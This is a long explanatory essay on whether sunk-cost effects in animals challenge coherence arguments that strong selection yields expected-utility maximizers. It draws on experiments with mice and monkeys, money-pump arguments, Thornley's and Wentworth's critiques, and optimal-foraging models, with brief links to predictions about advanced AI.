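# Animal sunk-cost behavior as evidence on whether strong selection produces coherent, forward-looking agents

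## What a sunk cost is and why animals are used to test the claim

A sunk cost is time, effort or money already spent that no present choice can recover. On the night of a concert, the price of a ticket that nobody will refund or buy is sunk, because the holder has lost the same amount whether she goes or stays at home. Standard economic advice is to ignore sunk costs and compare only each option's future costs and benefits. But people often sit through a bad film because they paid to see it. Psychologists use the term "sunk-cost effect" for a greater tendency to continue because one has already spent more, when the remaining costs and benefits are the same. A related effect is a preference for whatever cost more, as when someone with two identical dinners in the fridge eats the more expensive one. Biologists who looked for the sunk-cost effect in animals named it the Concorde fallacy, after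 the airliner that Britain and France kept paying for.

Natural selection gives some reason to expect animals to ignore sunk costs. It has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years, and an animal that wastes food, time or energy will on average leave fewer descendants than a rival that does not. Yet some animals seem to take into account the time and effort they have already put in. In a 2025 field experiment, *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns*, wild monkeys carried slices of cucumber to the sea to wash off the sand. Some walked upright because their hands were full, which takes a monkey a lot of energy. The researchers calculated that about 2.4 seconds of washing per slice was optimal, but the monkeys washed for longer, and the researchers attributed some of the excess to the sunk cost of the walk. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects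 in a psychomotor task*, both species persisted five to seven times longer than was optimal in a laboratory task they could abandon at any point.

These findings bear on the more general claim that strong pressure to perform well pushes any agent toward choosing as if it maximized the expected value of future outcomes. People who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave often discuss a family of arguments for this claim, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known introduction to them. Natural selection is one such pressure, and it has acted for a very long time. If the animals it shaped still count sunk costs, then the general claim is wrong somewhere, it does not cover animals, or the animals are behaving more sensibly than it appears.

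### The terms

A forward-looking choice depends only on what can still happen. Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a suggestion from a blog discussion to pretend now and then that you were "magically teleported into your current situation" and decide from there. A walker caught by rain an hour up a hill would consider how far away the summit is and how bad the weather will get. The hour she has already walked matters only because it brought her closer to the summit.

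An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of o under that option and the utility function u assigns each outcome a number. Suppose someone rates a dry picnic at 10, a wet one at 0 and a museum visit at 6. The picnic has a higher expected utility than the museum if the chance of dry weather is 70% (7 versus 6), but a lower one if the chance is 50% (5 versus 6).

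A coherent agent makes choices that fit together as if it were maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function. It doesn't have to calculate anything. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example of incoherence from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A man who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will pay for one taxi ride after another and end up where he began. No utility function fits his preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one before it, all the way around the circle.

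What the utility function may score turns out to matter a good deal. A state-based utility function scores the resulting state of the world, whatever path led to it. A trajectory utility function scores whole histories, so that the path itself can matter. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses an ordinary holiday to bring out the difference. Someone who flies to Paris and comes home again is back where she started, minus the fare. If the function scores only her location and her bank balance, the airline has tricked her out of her money; if it scores histories, she has bought a week in Paris. (One could also rescue the holiday by counting her memories as part of the final state, a move that will come up again with animals.)

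Whether sunk costs can matter to a coherent agent also depends on the choice of utility function. A climber whose utility depends only on where she is and how she feels has no reason to continue just because she has already climbed 900 metres. A climber who cares about finishing what she began does have a reason, and her choices can still be coherent. This freedom to choose the function is risky because some utility function fits any history of behavior, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out.

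### Same future, different pasts

The basic test for a sunk-cost effect compares two situations in which a chooser has already spent different amounts, s, but must still spend the same amount, r, to get the same reward. A forward-looking chooser's probability of continuing depends on r and the reward, but not on s. If that probability rises with s while r and the reward stay fixed, the chooser shows the effect.

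Researchers asked 484 children aged four to seven about a girl who climbs a steep hill and an easy one, picks an identical flower on each, and can keep only one, according to Infobae's *Por qué los niños abandonan actividades sin culpa* (2026). Four- and five-year-olds answered at chance when asked which flower she would keep, even after the experimenters had asked them which took more work. Chance is the correct score because the flowers offer the same future benefit, but a child who had not followed the story would score the same. Six- and seven-year-olds leaned toward the flower from the steep hill after being asked which would be more of a waste to throw away, and away from it after being asked which would be more of a waste to get. Both leanings fail the test because they let past effort affect the choice, whether for or against an option.

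Mother mice passed a version of the test in an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva (1991), which Branwen's essay describes by quoting the psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton. On the eighth day of nursing, the experimenters put a strange male in with each mother and measured how fiercely she defended her litter. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth, others had raised eight, and a third group had raised eight until the experimenters took four away, three to four hours before the intruder arrived. Mothers in the third group had the same number of pups to protect as those in the first and had put in about twice the effort, but they fought no harder than the first group. Mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either. In a fourth group, the experimenters removed the pups and returned them after ten minutes to control for the disturbance. The finding of no difference is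 only as reliable as the experiment's power to detect one, but the design is what the test requires.

Experimenters can vary the number of lever presses already made (s) and the number remaining (r) over many values. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports that mice often returned to a lever that had come to require an unreasonable number of presses, and then kept pressing until the food arrived. To test whether sunk costs were responsible, the researchers calculated how often mice completed a trial as a function of r and, separately, of s. But trials that reach forty presses are not a random sample, because those in which the mouse was less motivated have already ended.

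That is one of several ways in which two futures can look the same to an experimenter but differ for the animal. Effort may have left the animal hungrier or more tired, so that the same food is now worth more or less to it. Past effort can also carry information. Suppose that a lever delivers food after some fixed number of presses between 1 and 100, and that the animal has no idea which. The first press has a 1 in 100 chance of producing food. After sixty presses without reward, the number must lie between 61 and 100, so the next press has a 1 in 40 chance. The animal's only evidence that its chances have improved is the sixty unrewarded presses. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom Branwen quotes, make the general point that past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision to continue only when the chance of success at the next step is exactly constant. The capuchins and rhesus monkeys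 fit this account in part. Their sunk-cost effects were weaker when a signal marked a change in the length of the trial, as expected if some of their persistence came from not knowing how much was left.

Passing the sunk-cost test is also different from being efficient. Behavioral ecologists usually measure efficiency by the rate of gain, and *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* judges real choices against the ideal of maximizing that rate. Suppose a squirrel has a half-opened nut that holds 6 units of energy and needs another 30 seconds' work. If the rest of the wood yields 0.1 units a second (the background rate), the squirrel could gain 3 units elsewhere in that time, so it should carry on. If the wood yields 0.3, it could gain 9 and should leave. A squirrel that always finishes its nuts passes the sunk-cost test, since its past effort makes no difference to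 what it does, but it gains less energy than it could in a rich wood. Another squirrel might become less willing to leave a nut the longer it has worked on it. In a wood where long-worked nuts are nearly always about to open, it forages about as well as a squirrel can, yet it fails a test in which every nut needs exactly 30 more seconds, however long it has been worked on. For the food-washing monkeys, washing past 2.4 seconds is inefficient by the researchers' model, but it points to a sunk cost only if monkeys that put more effort into reaching the water wash for longer than those that put in less.

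Animals have an advantage over people as test subjects. A person who keeps funding a failing project may be protecting a reputation or spending someone else's money. Concorde is a doubtful example, since the politicians who kept the project going may each have had sound reasons to do so. An animal pressing a lever has no such motives. Thomas Zentall's review *Macphail (1987) Revisited* gives a reason to expect animals to be immune to the fallacy, because humans may commit it by following a cultural rule against waste, and animals do not learn such rules. Others have suspected that the effect requires elaborate thinking, which *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012) set out to test. The drawback of using animals is that they cannot be told what their options are. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) explains that they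 have to learn about them through training, which can change their condition.

### Three meanings of rationality

Whether an animal that fails the test is irrational depends on what "rational" means. Alex Kacelnik, a zoologist at Oxford, separated three meanings in a 2006 essay. For philosophers and psychologists, a belief or action is rational if the thinker arrived at it by reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent with one another, whatever process produced them and whatever end they serve. Biologists call an animal rational if its choices maximize its inclusive fitness (roughly, its genetic contribution to later generations, through relatives as well as offspring) over the range of circumstances in which its species evolved. This report mostly uses the last two meanings, economic and biological rationality.

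Kacelnik gives the example of a man who, over one dinner, chooses lamb over ice cream, then ice cream over coffee, then coffee over lamb. These choices form a circle like the taxi rider's, and an economist who knew only the dishes would have to call the man inconsistent. But he was hungry when he chose the lamb and full when he turned it down, and a single scale of value fits all three choices once his hunger is taken into account. Unlike the taxi rider, who lost his fares, he also lost nothing by choosing this way. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik make the general point in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) that the value of an option depends jointly on its properties and on the state of the chooser.

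An animal can therefore make choices that look inconsistent and still do well, and it may even need to make such choices. Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* describes a case from Kacelnik and his colleagues in which animals occasionally try options that yield less energy, to check whether the environment has changed. Their choices then appear circular, though the sampling serves them well. Conversely, a bird that always preferred red beads to berries, and berries to seeds, would have consistent preferences but would starve.

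The two standards sometimes agree. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, offered male flies females from ten inbred lines, two lines at a time. The males' choices ranked the lines in a single consistent order, and the males who chose this way had more offspring. This is limited evidence of utility maximization, because an agent that maximizes utility should also prefer more of a good thing to less, and choices between pairs of items don't test that. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports a stricter test, which looks for contradictions across sequences of choices between different amounts of food, and finds that the worms choose as if they maximized utility. Consistent choice evidently does not require much of a brain, but selection does not always produce it. Huneman and Martens, in *The behavioural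 ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017), list violations in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and amoebas, though they think many of these disappear when the behavior is described better.

Whether a sunk-cost effect is irrational depends on which of these standards is applied. It is economically irrational if no reasonable, fixed utility function fits the animal's choices, even after accounting for its hunger, fatigue and knowledge. It is biologically irrational if an available alternative would have left more descendants in the places where the species evolved. The squirrel with the trick nuts could be economically irrational without being biologically irrational.

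### The inference under test

The argument that sunk-cost behavior threatens can now be set out in steps.

1. Selection removes waste. Where inherited ways of choosing compete, the ones that throw resources away die out.
2. Incoherent choosers waste resources. Sooner or later they follow a dominated strategy, a plan that does no better than some available alternative in any circumstance and worse in at least one.
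3. So strongly selected agents are coherent.
4. Animals are strongly selected.
5. So animals are coherent.
6. A coherent agent with a state-based utility function ignores sunk costs.

If the steps hold and animals care only about resulting states, they should pass the same-future, different-past test. A real failure would mean that at least one step is false or that animals care about more than resulting states.

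Elliott Thornley reconstructs a parallel argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, with "sufficiently-advanced artificial agents" instead of strongly selected ones, and then disputes the theorems it rests on. People sometimes reverse step 2 and say that wasteful choosers are incoherent. This would not support step 3, because it leaves room for incoherent choosers that waste nothing. The reversed claim is also not always true, since a man who enjoys burning banknotes, and does so whenever he can afford to, may be entirely coherent.

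Formal argument bears on steps 2 and 6. John Wentworth gives an example against the strong reading of step 2 in *Why Subagents?* and returns to it in *Why Not Subagents?*. A market of traders who each maximize utility can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole maximizes no utility function, because its preferences depend on how it reached its current state. If an animal can be like such a market, its past could shape its choices without making it worse off.

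Evolutionary models bear on step 1. Felix Höffler's *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't* analyses a two-stage decision in which sticking with the earlier choice lowers payoffs but speeds up adaptation, because it penalises bad first choices more heavily. It also slows population growth in the long run, so the model gives the habit only qualified support. Less formal explanations are common. RMF24's *Dlaczego bardziej cenimy to, za co przyszło nam drożej zapłacić?*, a report on experiments with mice at Stanford, suggests that where food was scarce, valuing what was hard to get could have kept animals trying. This is plausible, but without a model nobody can say whether the gain from persistence exceeds the loss from bad investments. Some biologists would reject step 1 in the form the argument needs. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted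 Capuchin Monkeys* states that "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence", but experiments on how monkeys choose are limited evidence for so broad a claim.

Field observations bear on step 4 because they show animals in roughly the conditions they evolved in. An animal that chooses badly in a lever experiment may be following a rule that works well everywhere its ancestors lived. If so, its mistake shows the limits of the rule but is little evidence of how strong selection was.

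Laboratory experiments are mainly evidence on whether the conflict exists, that is, whether animals fail the test when the future really is the same. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, for instance, mice grew more likely to keep waiting for food the longer they had already waited, even after accounting for the time left. Studies of animals' internal states bear on the same question, and also on step 6, because they help settle what an animal's utility function could reasonably include. Trained AI systems are evidence on whether steps 1 to 3 hold when selection happens through training instead of births and deaths, but they have no bearing on steps 4 and 5.

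## What coherence arguments predict about an agent that counts past costs

Coherence arguments link inconsistent choices to losses. The best-known kind is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts and that leaves it where it began but poorer. Omohundro's taxi rider is one example, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another. A man whose preferences among pizza toppings also run in a circle pays a penny to have pineapple instead of mushroom, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He would have done better to keep the first slice and the penny, so his strategy was dominated. The argument doesn't favor any particular topping, since any of the six possible rankings of the three would have saved his penny.

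An agent can also lose without trading in a circle. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could have saved more people by moving the money. If no reallocation would save more lives, his decisions must fit a single price per life, apart from perhaps a few items too large for the budget. He need not have thought of a price. Nobody else has to decide what a life is worth either, because the test compares how many lives the same money could save. This example suits animals better than the pizza one, because animals use energy and time all day but are rarely offered trades.

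### The axioms

The standard result behind talk of expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a recent statement of it for mathematicians. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it assumes four things about them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so that it prefers one of them or is indifferent.
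- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then a gamble between L and N beats M when L is likely enough, and loses to M when N is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

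An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The function's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices.

Losses do not appear in the theorem. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect each axiom to losses by describing how an agent that violated it could end up worse off. The pizza argument concerns transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with a coin toss added beforehand, where heads means you get nothing.

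Suppose a switch determines which prize you will play for if a coin lands tails, and it is set to the certain $1 million. Before the toss you have the second pair of options, so you pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. The coin lands tails. You now have the first pair of options, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. If the coin had landed heads, you would have lost only one penny, but leaving the switch alone would have been better either way. You reversed your choice partway through a plan, although you had already allowed for everything that happened. An agent that counts past costs is liable to reverse its choices in the same way.

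### A fox and a frozen layer

Suppose a fox smells a buried cache of food that would give it 10 units of energy. The fox first uses 4 units digging. Half the time it then reaches the food, and half the time it hits a layer of frozen soil that would take 12 more units to dig through. Assume that the fox can tell how much digging is left, and that only food and effort matter to it. A forward-looking fox stops at the frozen layer, because continuing would use 12 units of energy to gain 10.

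A second fox adds each unit of work it has already done to the value of finishing. When it reaches the frozen layer, finishing seems worth 10 + 4 = 14, which is more than the 12 units of work remaining, so it keeps digging. It won't change its mind later either, because five units further down, finishing seems worth 19 and only 7 units of work remain.

| Ground | First fox, which stops at the frozen layer | Second fox, which digs on |
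|---|---|---|
| Soft (half the time) | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 4 = +6 |
| Frozen (half the time) | −4 | 10 − 16 = −6 |
| Average per cache | +1 | 0 |

The second fox does as well as the first in soft ground and worse in frozen ground, so its plan is dominated. This is true however often the ground is frozen, although the frequency affects the size of the loss.

The hospital argument gives the same result as the table without counting food and effort in the same unit. Suppose each fox has 800 units of effort and a wood full of caches. The second fox always spends 4 units on a cache and spends another 12 half the time, an average of 10, so it digs up 80 caches and eats 80 meals. The first spends only 4 units per cache and gets a meal from half of them, so it starts 200 holes and eats 100 meals, 20 more than the second for the same effort.

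The second fox also contradicts itself when caches are scarce. It would turn down a fresh cache that was certain to take 11 units of work, because the food is worth only 10. Yet it accepts 12 more units of work on a hole it has already started. If it reversed both decisions, it would have the same amount of food and one more unit of energy.

A version of Allais's switch applies to a fox that counts past costs. Before it starts digging, it has no past costs to count, and it prefers stopping at the frozen layer to digging through. It should therefore accept a small loss to commit itself to stopping. Once it reaches the frozen layer, it should accept another small loss to undo the commitment. Foxes don't make such commitments, but some people do. A gambler might leave his bank card at home so that he can't chase his losses, then take a taxi back to fetch it. He has put up with the inconvenience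 of going without his card and paid the taxi fare, only to carry out the plan he was trying to avoid.

The average loss is 1 unit per cache, because half the time the fox spends another 12 units on a meal worth 10. In general, let V be the value of the prize, s what the agent has already spent when the bad news comes, r what it must still spend to finish, and q the probability of bad news. The habit changes what the agent does only if r is more than V but less than V + s. The average loss is q × (r − V), which is less than q × s. An animal that gets its bad news early therefore can't lose much by this habit on any one decision. Repeated bad news can cause larger losses because s keeps growing. If the fox got through the frozen layer and then met a rock that would take 20 units to dig around, it would value finishing at 10 + 16 = 26, keep digging, and spend 36 units in all on a meal worth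 10.

The loss may not look like waste. Suppose the food is worth 9 instead of 10, and the second fox knows it will never be able to stop. It would lose an average of 1 unit per cache, so it sensibly leaves them all alone. The first fox still gains half a unit per cache. An observer would see the second fox walk past food, with no reason to suspect a sunk-cost effect.

### Adding selection

A money pump shows that an agent could have done better, but it gives no reason to think the agent will learn to. Predictions about real agents need a further step. Omohundro, writing about self-improving machines, held that a system without a utility function has "vulnerabilities" through which it loses resources for no benefit. Levine's version of the step is that competition may, over time, favor agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to. John Wentworth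 has proposed a research program on "selection theorems", which are results about what kinds of agent a broad class of environments will select for. A coherence argument can become a selection theorem if something in the environment removes agents that lose resources for nothing.

For the foxes, natural selection plays this role. Imagine two lines of foxes that differ only in whether they add past effort to the value of finishing. The line that quits has one more unit of energy per cache to turn into cubs, and selection acts only on that difference. If only one cache in a hundred lay under frozen soil, the difference would be 0.02 units per cache, which might be too small to matter beside luck and disease. Katja Grace allows for this in her statement of coherence arguments, noting that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses may never arise.

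Making better choices can also use up resources. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer may have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits. It also cites a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms, so agents must approximate. Selection can be expected to remove waste only when avoiding it uses fewer resources than the waste does. To stop digging at the right moment, the fox has to estimate how deep the frozen layer is. If maintaining the brain tissue for that estimate uses more than 1 unit per cache, the line of foxes that keeps digging has the advantage.

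The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that coherence arguments alone do not imply goal-directed behavior. They need an added assumption, such as that the agent does not value some resource for its own sake. Otherwise nothing the agent does has to count as a loss. If the second fox enjoyed digging, those 12 units of effort might not be a loss to it.

Energy is a resource of this kind, because energy a fox uses for digging is not available for raising cubs, however the fox feels about digging. But the fox that loves digging is coherent and follows no dominated strategy by its own standards, and selection still acts against it just as it acts against the fox that miscounts. Selection also has no effect on an inconsistency that never reduces the number of descendants. A selection argument based on energy therefore leads first to biological rationality, and to economic rationality only to the extent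 that inconsistent choices reduce an animal's food, time or safety.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes step 2 of the argument in the previous section, that incoherent agents are bound to waste resources. People in AI safety have concluded from several theorems that an agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, but Thornley denies that any theorem implies this. The theorems of Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not, because dominated strategies do not appear in any of them. Dutch book arguments do involve dominated strategies, since they describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

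Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to being a coherence theorem. It shows that a policy for choosing an action after an observation is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky described his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

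Thornley thinks the argument fails at completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each is indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to either pot would make her prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg would not make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent them, because assigning the egg and the album equal utility would imply that she prefers the egg once a dollar is added.

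The obvious money pump against such an agent goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo, with a preferential gap between them. She turns down Lisbon and accepts Oslo. The Lisbon firm then makes a second offer at slightly lower pay. The gap is wide enough that she still has no preference between this offer and Oslo, so she might accept it and end up with a strictly worse job than the one she turned down.

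But her preferences don't force her to accept the second offer. Thornley suggests that she could follow a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. This policy protects her from every money pump of this kind. It also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can think ahead. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Petersen (2023) has since turned the idea into a formal choice rule.

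Her policy also fails the test for forward-looking choice. Suppose a colleague in Oslo has the same preferences and gets the same lower offer from Lisbon, but never had the higher one. The colleague is free to accept and the woman is not, so they may choose differently even though only their pasts differ, and without either of them wasting anything.

Johan Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump that does force an agent with incomplete preferences to lose. But it relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which the rationality of choosing an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. This principle nearly rules out counting sunk costs, so using Gustafsson's pump to argue that coherent agents ignore the past assumes much of the conclusion.

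Yudkowsky replied under the essay that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object when someone swaps one for the other, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. He argued that this, combined with Wald's theorem, gives a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following Thornley's policy would object to the swap. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. He noted that a rock also escapes domination, and that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes any from it. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, whereas his agent has real but incomplete preferences.

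Thornley seems to be right on the narrow logical question, since his policy does block the money pumps for completeness. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Some readers argued that an agent that sticks to its past decisions will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that it would have to after a wide enough variety of decisions, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Another reader urged him to account for the memory the policy needs and to ask whether the agent could put that memory to better use. This is a serious concern for an animal, because it would have to remember what it had rejected, and brains use a lot of energy.

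None of this helps the second fox, which trades food against effort at a fixed rate and so has no gap in its preferences for Thornley's policy to use. A problem that a reader found in the policy also illustrates this. Suppose the fox passes up a beetle worth 0.8 units to start digging, which is a sensible gamble, and then hits the frozen layer. It can now eat a smaller beetle nearby worth 0.5, go home with nothing, or dig on at a net loss of 2. All three are worse than the beetle it turned down, so the policy as first stated forbids them all. Thornley accepted a correction that applies the policy only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. Hitting the frozen layer resolves uncertainty, so the corrected policy lets the fox eat the smaller beetle and gives it no reason to keep digging.

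### Systems that refuse to trade

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings fits these preferences, but nobody can make the agent lose money by offering it swaps. He suggests thinking of it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so every swap makes one of them worse off, and that member vetoes it.

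This arrangement sometimes passes up gains. Thornley points out that an agent who accepts only trades it strictly prefers will sometimes end up with a dominated result. Suppose the woman already works in Lisbon, and taking the job in Oslo for a month would get her a better-paid job back in Lisbon. She has no strict preference for Oslo, so she stays in Lisbon and never gets the raise.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the disagreement through two characters. J argues that competition gives systems that control valuable resources an obvious reason not to let anyone pump resources out of them, but no similarly compelling reason to avoid path-dependent preferences. N replies that there is an obvious reason to avoid them, because path-dependent systems pass up gains.

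A committee of subagents can lose a good deal when each member can veto any move. Suppose a deer has one subagent that cares only about food and another that cares only about safety. The deer can move to a clearing with 3 more units of food and 1 less of safety, but the safety subagent vetoes the move. Later it can move to a thicket with 3 more units of safety and 1 less of food, and the food subagent vetoes that. If the changes add up, accepting both moves would have left each subagent 2 units better off. Wentworth revised his view along these lines in *Why Not Subagents?*. Subagents that can make binding commitments have reason to accept trades that hurt one of them now in exchange for better terms later, and the more of these bargains they strike, the more the committee behaves like a single agent with one utility function.

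For animals, N's reply seems to deserve more weight than J's claim. Squirrels rarely face a circle of trades that would exploit them, so being hard to exploit in this way is worth little to them. But a missed meal reduces a squirrel's number of descendants as much as a stolen meal of the same size. Selection should therefore act on missed gains as readily as on losses, provided the animal had some way of getting those gains.

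Wentworth's kind of path dependence also differs from a sunk-cost effect. His pizza agent cares about what it has now. It would refuse to swap a slice it found on the table as firmly as one it had queued for an hour to get. The squirrel that always finishes its nuts is path-dependent in the same sense.

### Internal state

In a summary of Wentworth's research program, Shah reasoned that evolution selects against agents that lose resources for no gain, so humans can likely be represented as maximizing expected utility. He added that this argument does not clearly work, because many coherence arguments implicitly assume that the agent has no internal state, which is false of humans. He also applied the argument to machine learning, where training probably also selects against waste. Wentworth replied that trained agents often have internal state too, so the same qualification should apply to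 them, and Shah agreed that this was worth spelling out.

The qualification matters because a money pump works by offering a series of choices to an agent whose preferences stay put. If the agent's condition changes between one trade and the next, a series that looks like a circle may be a run of good decisions, as it was for Kacelnik's diner. Suppose that 4 units of digging leave a third fox so hungry that the food is now worth 13 units to it instead of 10. At the frozen layer it should dig on, because 13 is more than 12. Someone watching from behind a tree would see it do exactly what the second fox does. But the second fox has paid 12 units for a meal worth 10, and the third has made a small profit. Selection has a reason to remove the second fox's habit and none to remove the third's. (Counting hunger as part of the outcome, like the memories of Paris, would restore the coherence argument.)

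Coherence arguments rule out unforced waste, in which an agent ends up with less when it could have had more, could have known it, and could have acted on that knowledge by giving up less than it wasted. They still allow an agent's past to affect its choices. The woman in Oslo remembers an offer and avoids a worse one. The third fox is hungrier than it was. An animal pressing a lever that has not yet produced a reward may have learned that one is near.

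Even past effort can affect a choice without causing a loss, if the options are tied. Suppose 10 units of digging remain and the food is worth 10. A fox that goes on after a long dig and gives up after a short one loses nothing. The same is true of a single choice across a preferential gap, say between a meal and the risk of meeting a wolf. But this exception is narrow, because the hospital argument applies as soon as the remaining costs differ. If an animal accepts 12 more units of work after a long dig and refuses 11 after a short one, for the same food and in the same condition, it could have eaten just as much and worked less. To count against the coherence arguments, an experiment has to show a pattern like this, not just that the animal's past affected its choice.

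## Evolutionary models of when selection favours choices that look inconsistent

Coherence arguments concern whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Biologists who model the evolution of behavior instead start with an environment, work out which way of choosing would leave the most descendants there, and then check whether those choices would look consistent. In several of their models, the choices look inconsistent. The best possible forager may prefer one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In a few models by economists, an animal or person that lets past costs affect its choices does better than one that ignores them.

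### The price of time

A gull finds a crab and a shrimp at the water's edge, and whichever it leaves will escape while it eats the other. The crab holds 10 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to eat. The shrimp holds 4 units and takes 2 seconds. The shrimp gives twice as much energy per second of eating, but the better choice also depends on how much the gull can find in the 8 seconds it saves by eating the shrimp. If foraging on the beach brings in 0.5 units a second on average, the shrimp and 8 seconds of foraging give 4 + 4 = 8 units, which is less than the crab. At 0.9 units a second, they give 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, which is more.

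A quicker way to do this sum is to calculate each item's net value, which is its energy minus the product of the background rate and its handling time.

| Background rate | Crab | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units a second | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 0.9 units a second | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 |

The two are equal at a rate of 0.75. Below that the gull should take the bigger meal, and above it the quicker one.

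These calculations assume that selection favors a high rate of energy gain. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), who tested this idea on starlings, argue that selection should do so when all else is equal. They define the long-term rate as the expected energy gained divided by the expected time spent gaining it. The assumption makes the models easy to check, but other factors often differ too, since the best feeding place may also be the most dangerous.

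Suppose now that the tide uncovers a bed of worms, which raises the background rate from 0.5 to 0.9. The gull, which previously took the crab and left the shrimp, now does the reverse, although it doesn't pick the worms either time. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when a less attractive C is also available. (The independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a different condition, about lotteries.) Real animals violate the principle too. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) mentions honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds.

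### Preferences that run in a circle

The gull's preferences become circular when the worm bed is richer. In this example, the bed yields 1.5 units a second and stays uncovered for hours, however much the gull eats, while crabs and shrimps still escape at once.

- Worms or crab: in the 10 seconds a crab takes, the worms yield 15 units, so the gull ignores the crab.
- Shrimp or worms: in the 2 seconds a shrimp takes, the worms yield 3 units, so the gull takes the shrimp and then goes back to the worms.
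- Crab or shrimp, on a bare beach that yields 0.1 units a second: the crab gives 10 units, and the shrimp with 8 seconds of foraging gives 4.8, so the gull takes the crab.

The gull prefers worms to crab, shrimp to worms, and crab to shrimp. A gull with a consistent ranking would gather less food in at least one of the three situations.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, used a model to prove that selection can favour choices that look inconsistent. Each food has an energy content, a handling time, and some probability of disappearing or reappearing, and the animal maximizes its long-term rate of gain. The strategy that evolves specifies which food to take from each set the animal might find, and for some values the best strategy is intransitive. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural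 selection* gives the two premises: the options available now indicate which ones will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time from the others. It also applies the result to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. She might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but prefer A once a third house comes on the market.

Earlier models of this kind relied on changes in the animal's condition, such as the hunger of Kacelnik's diner. The gull is equally hungry in all three situations, and only the beach differs.

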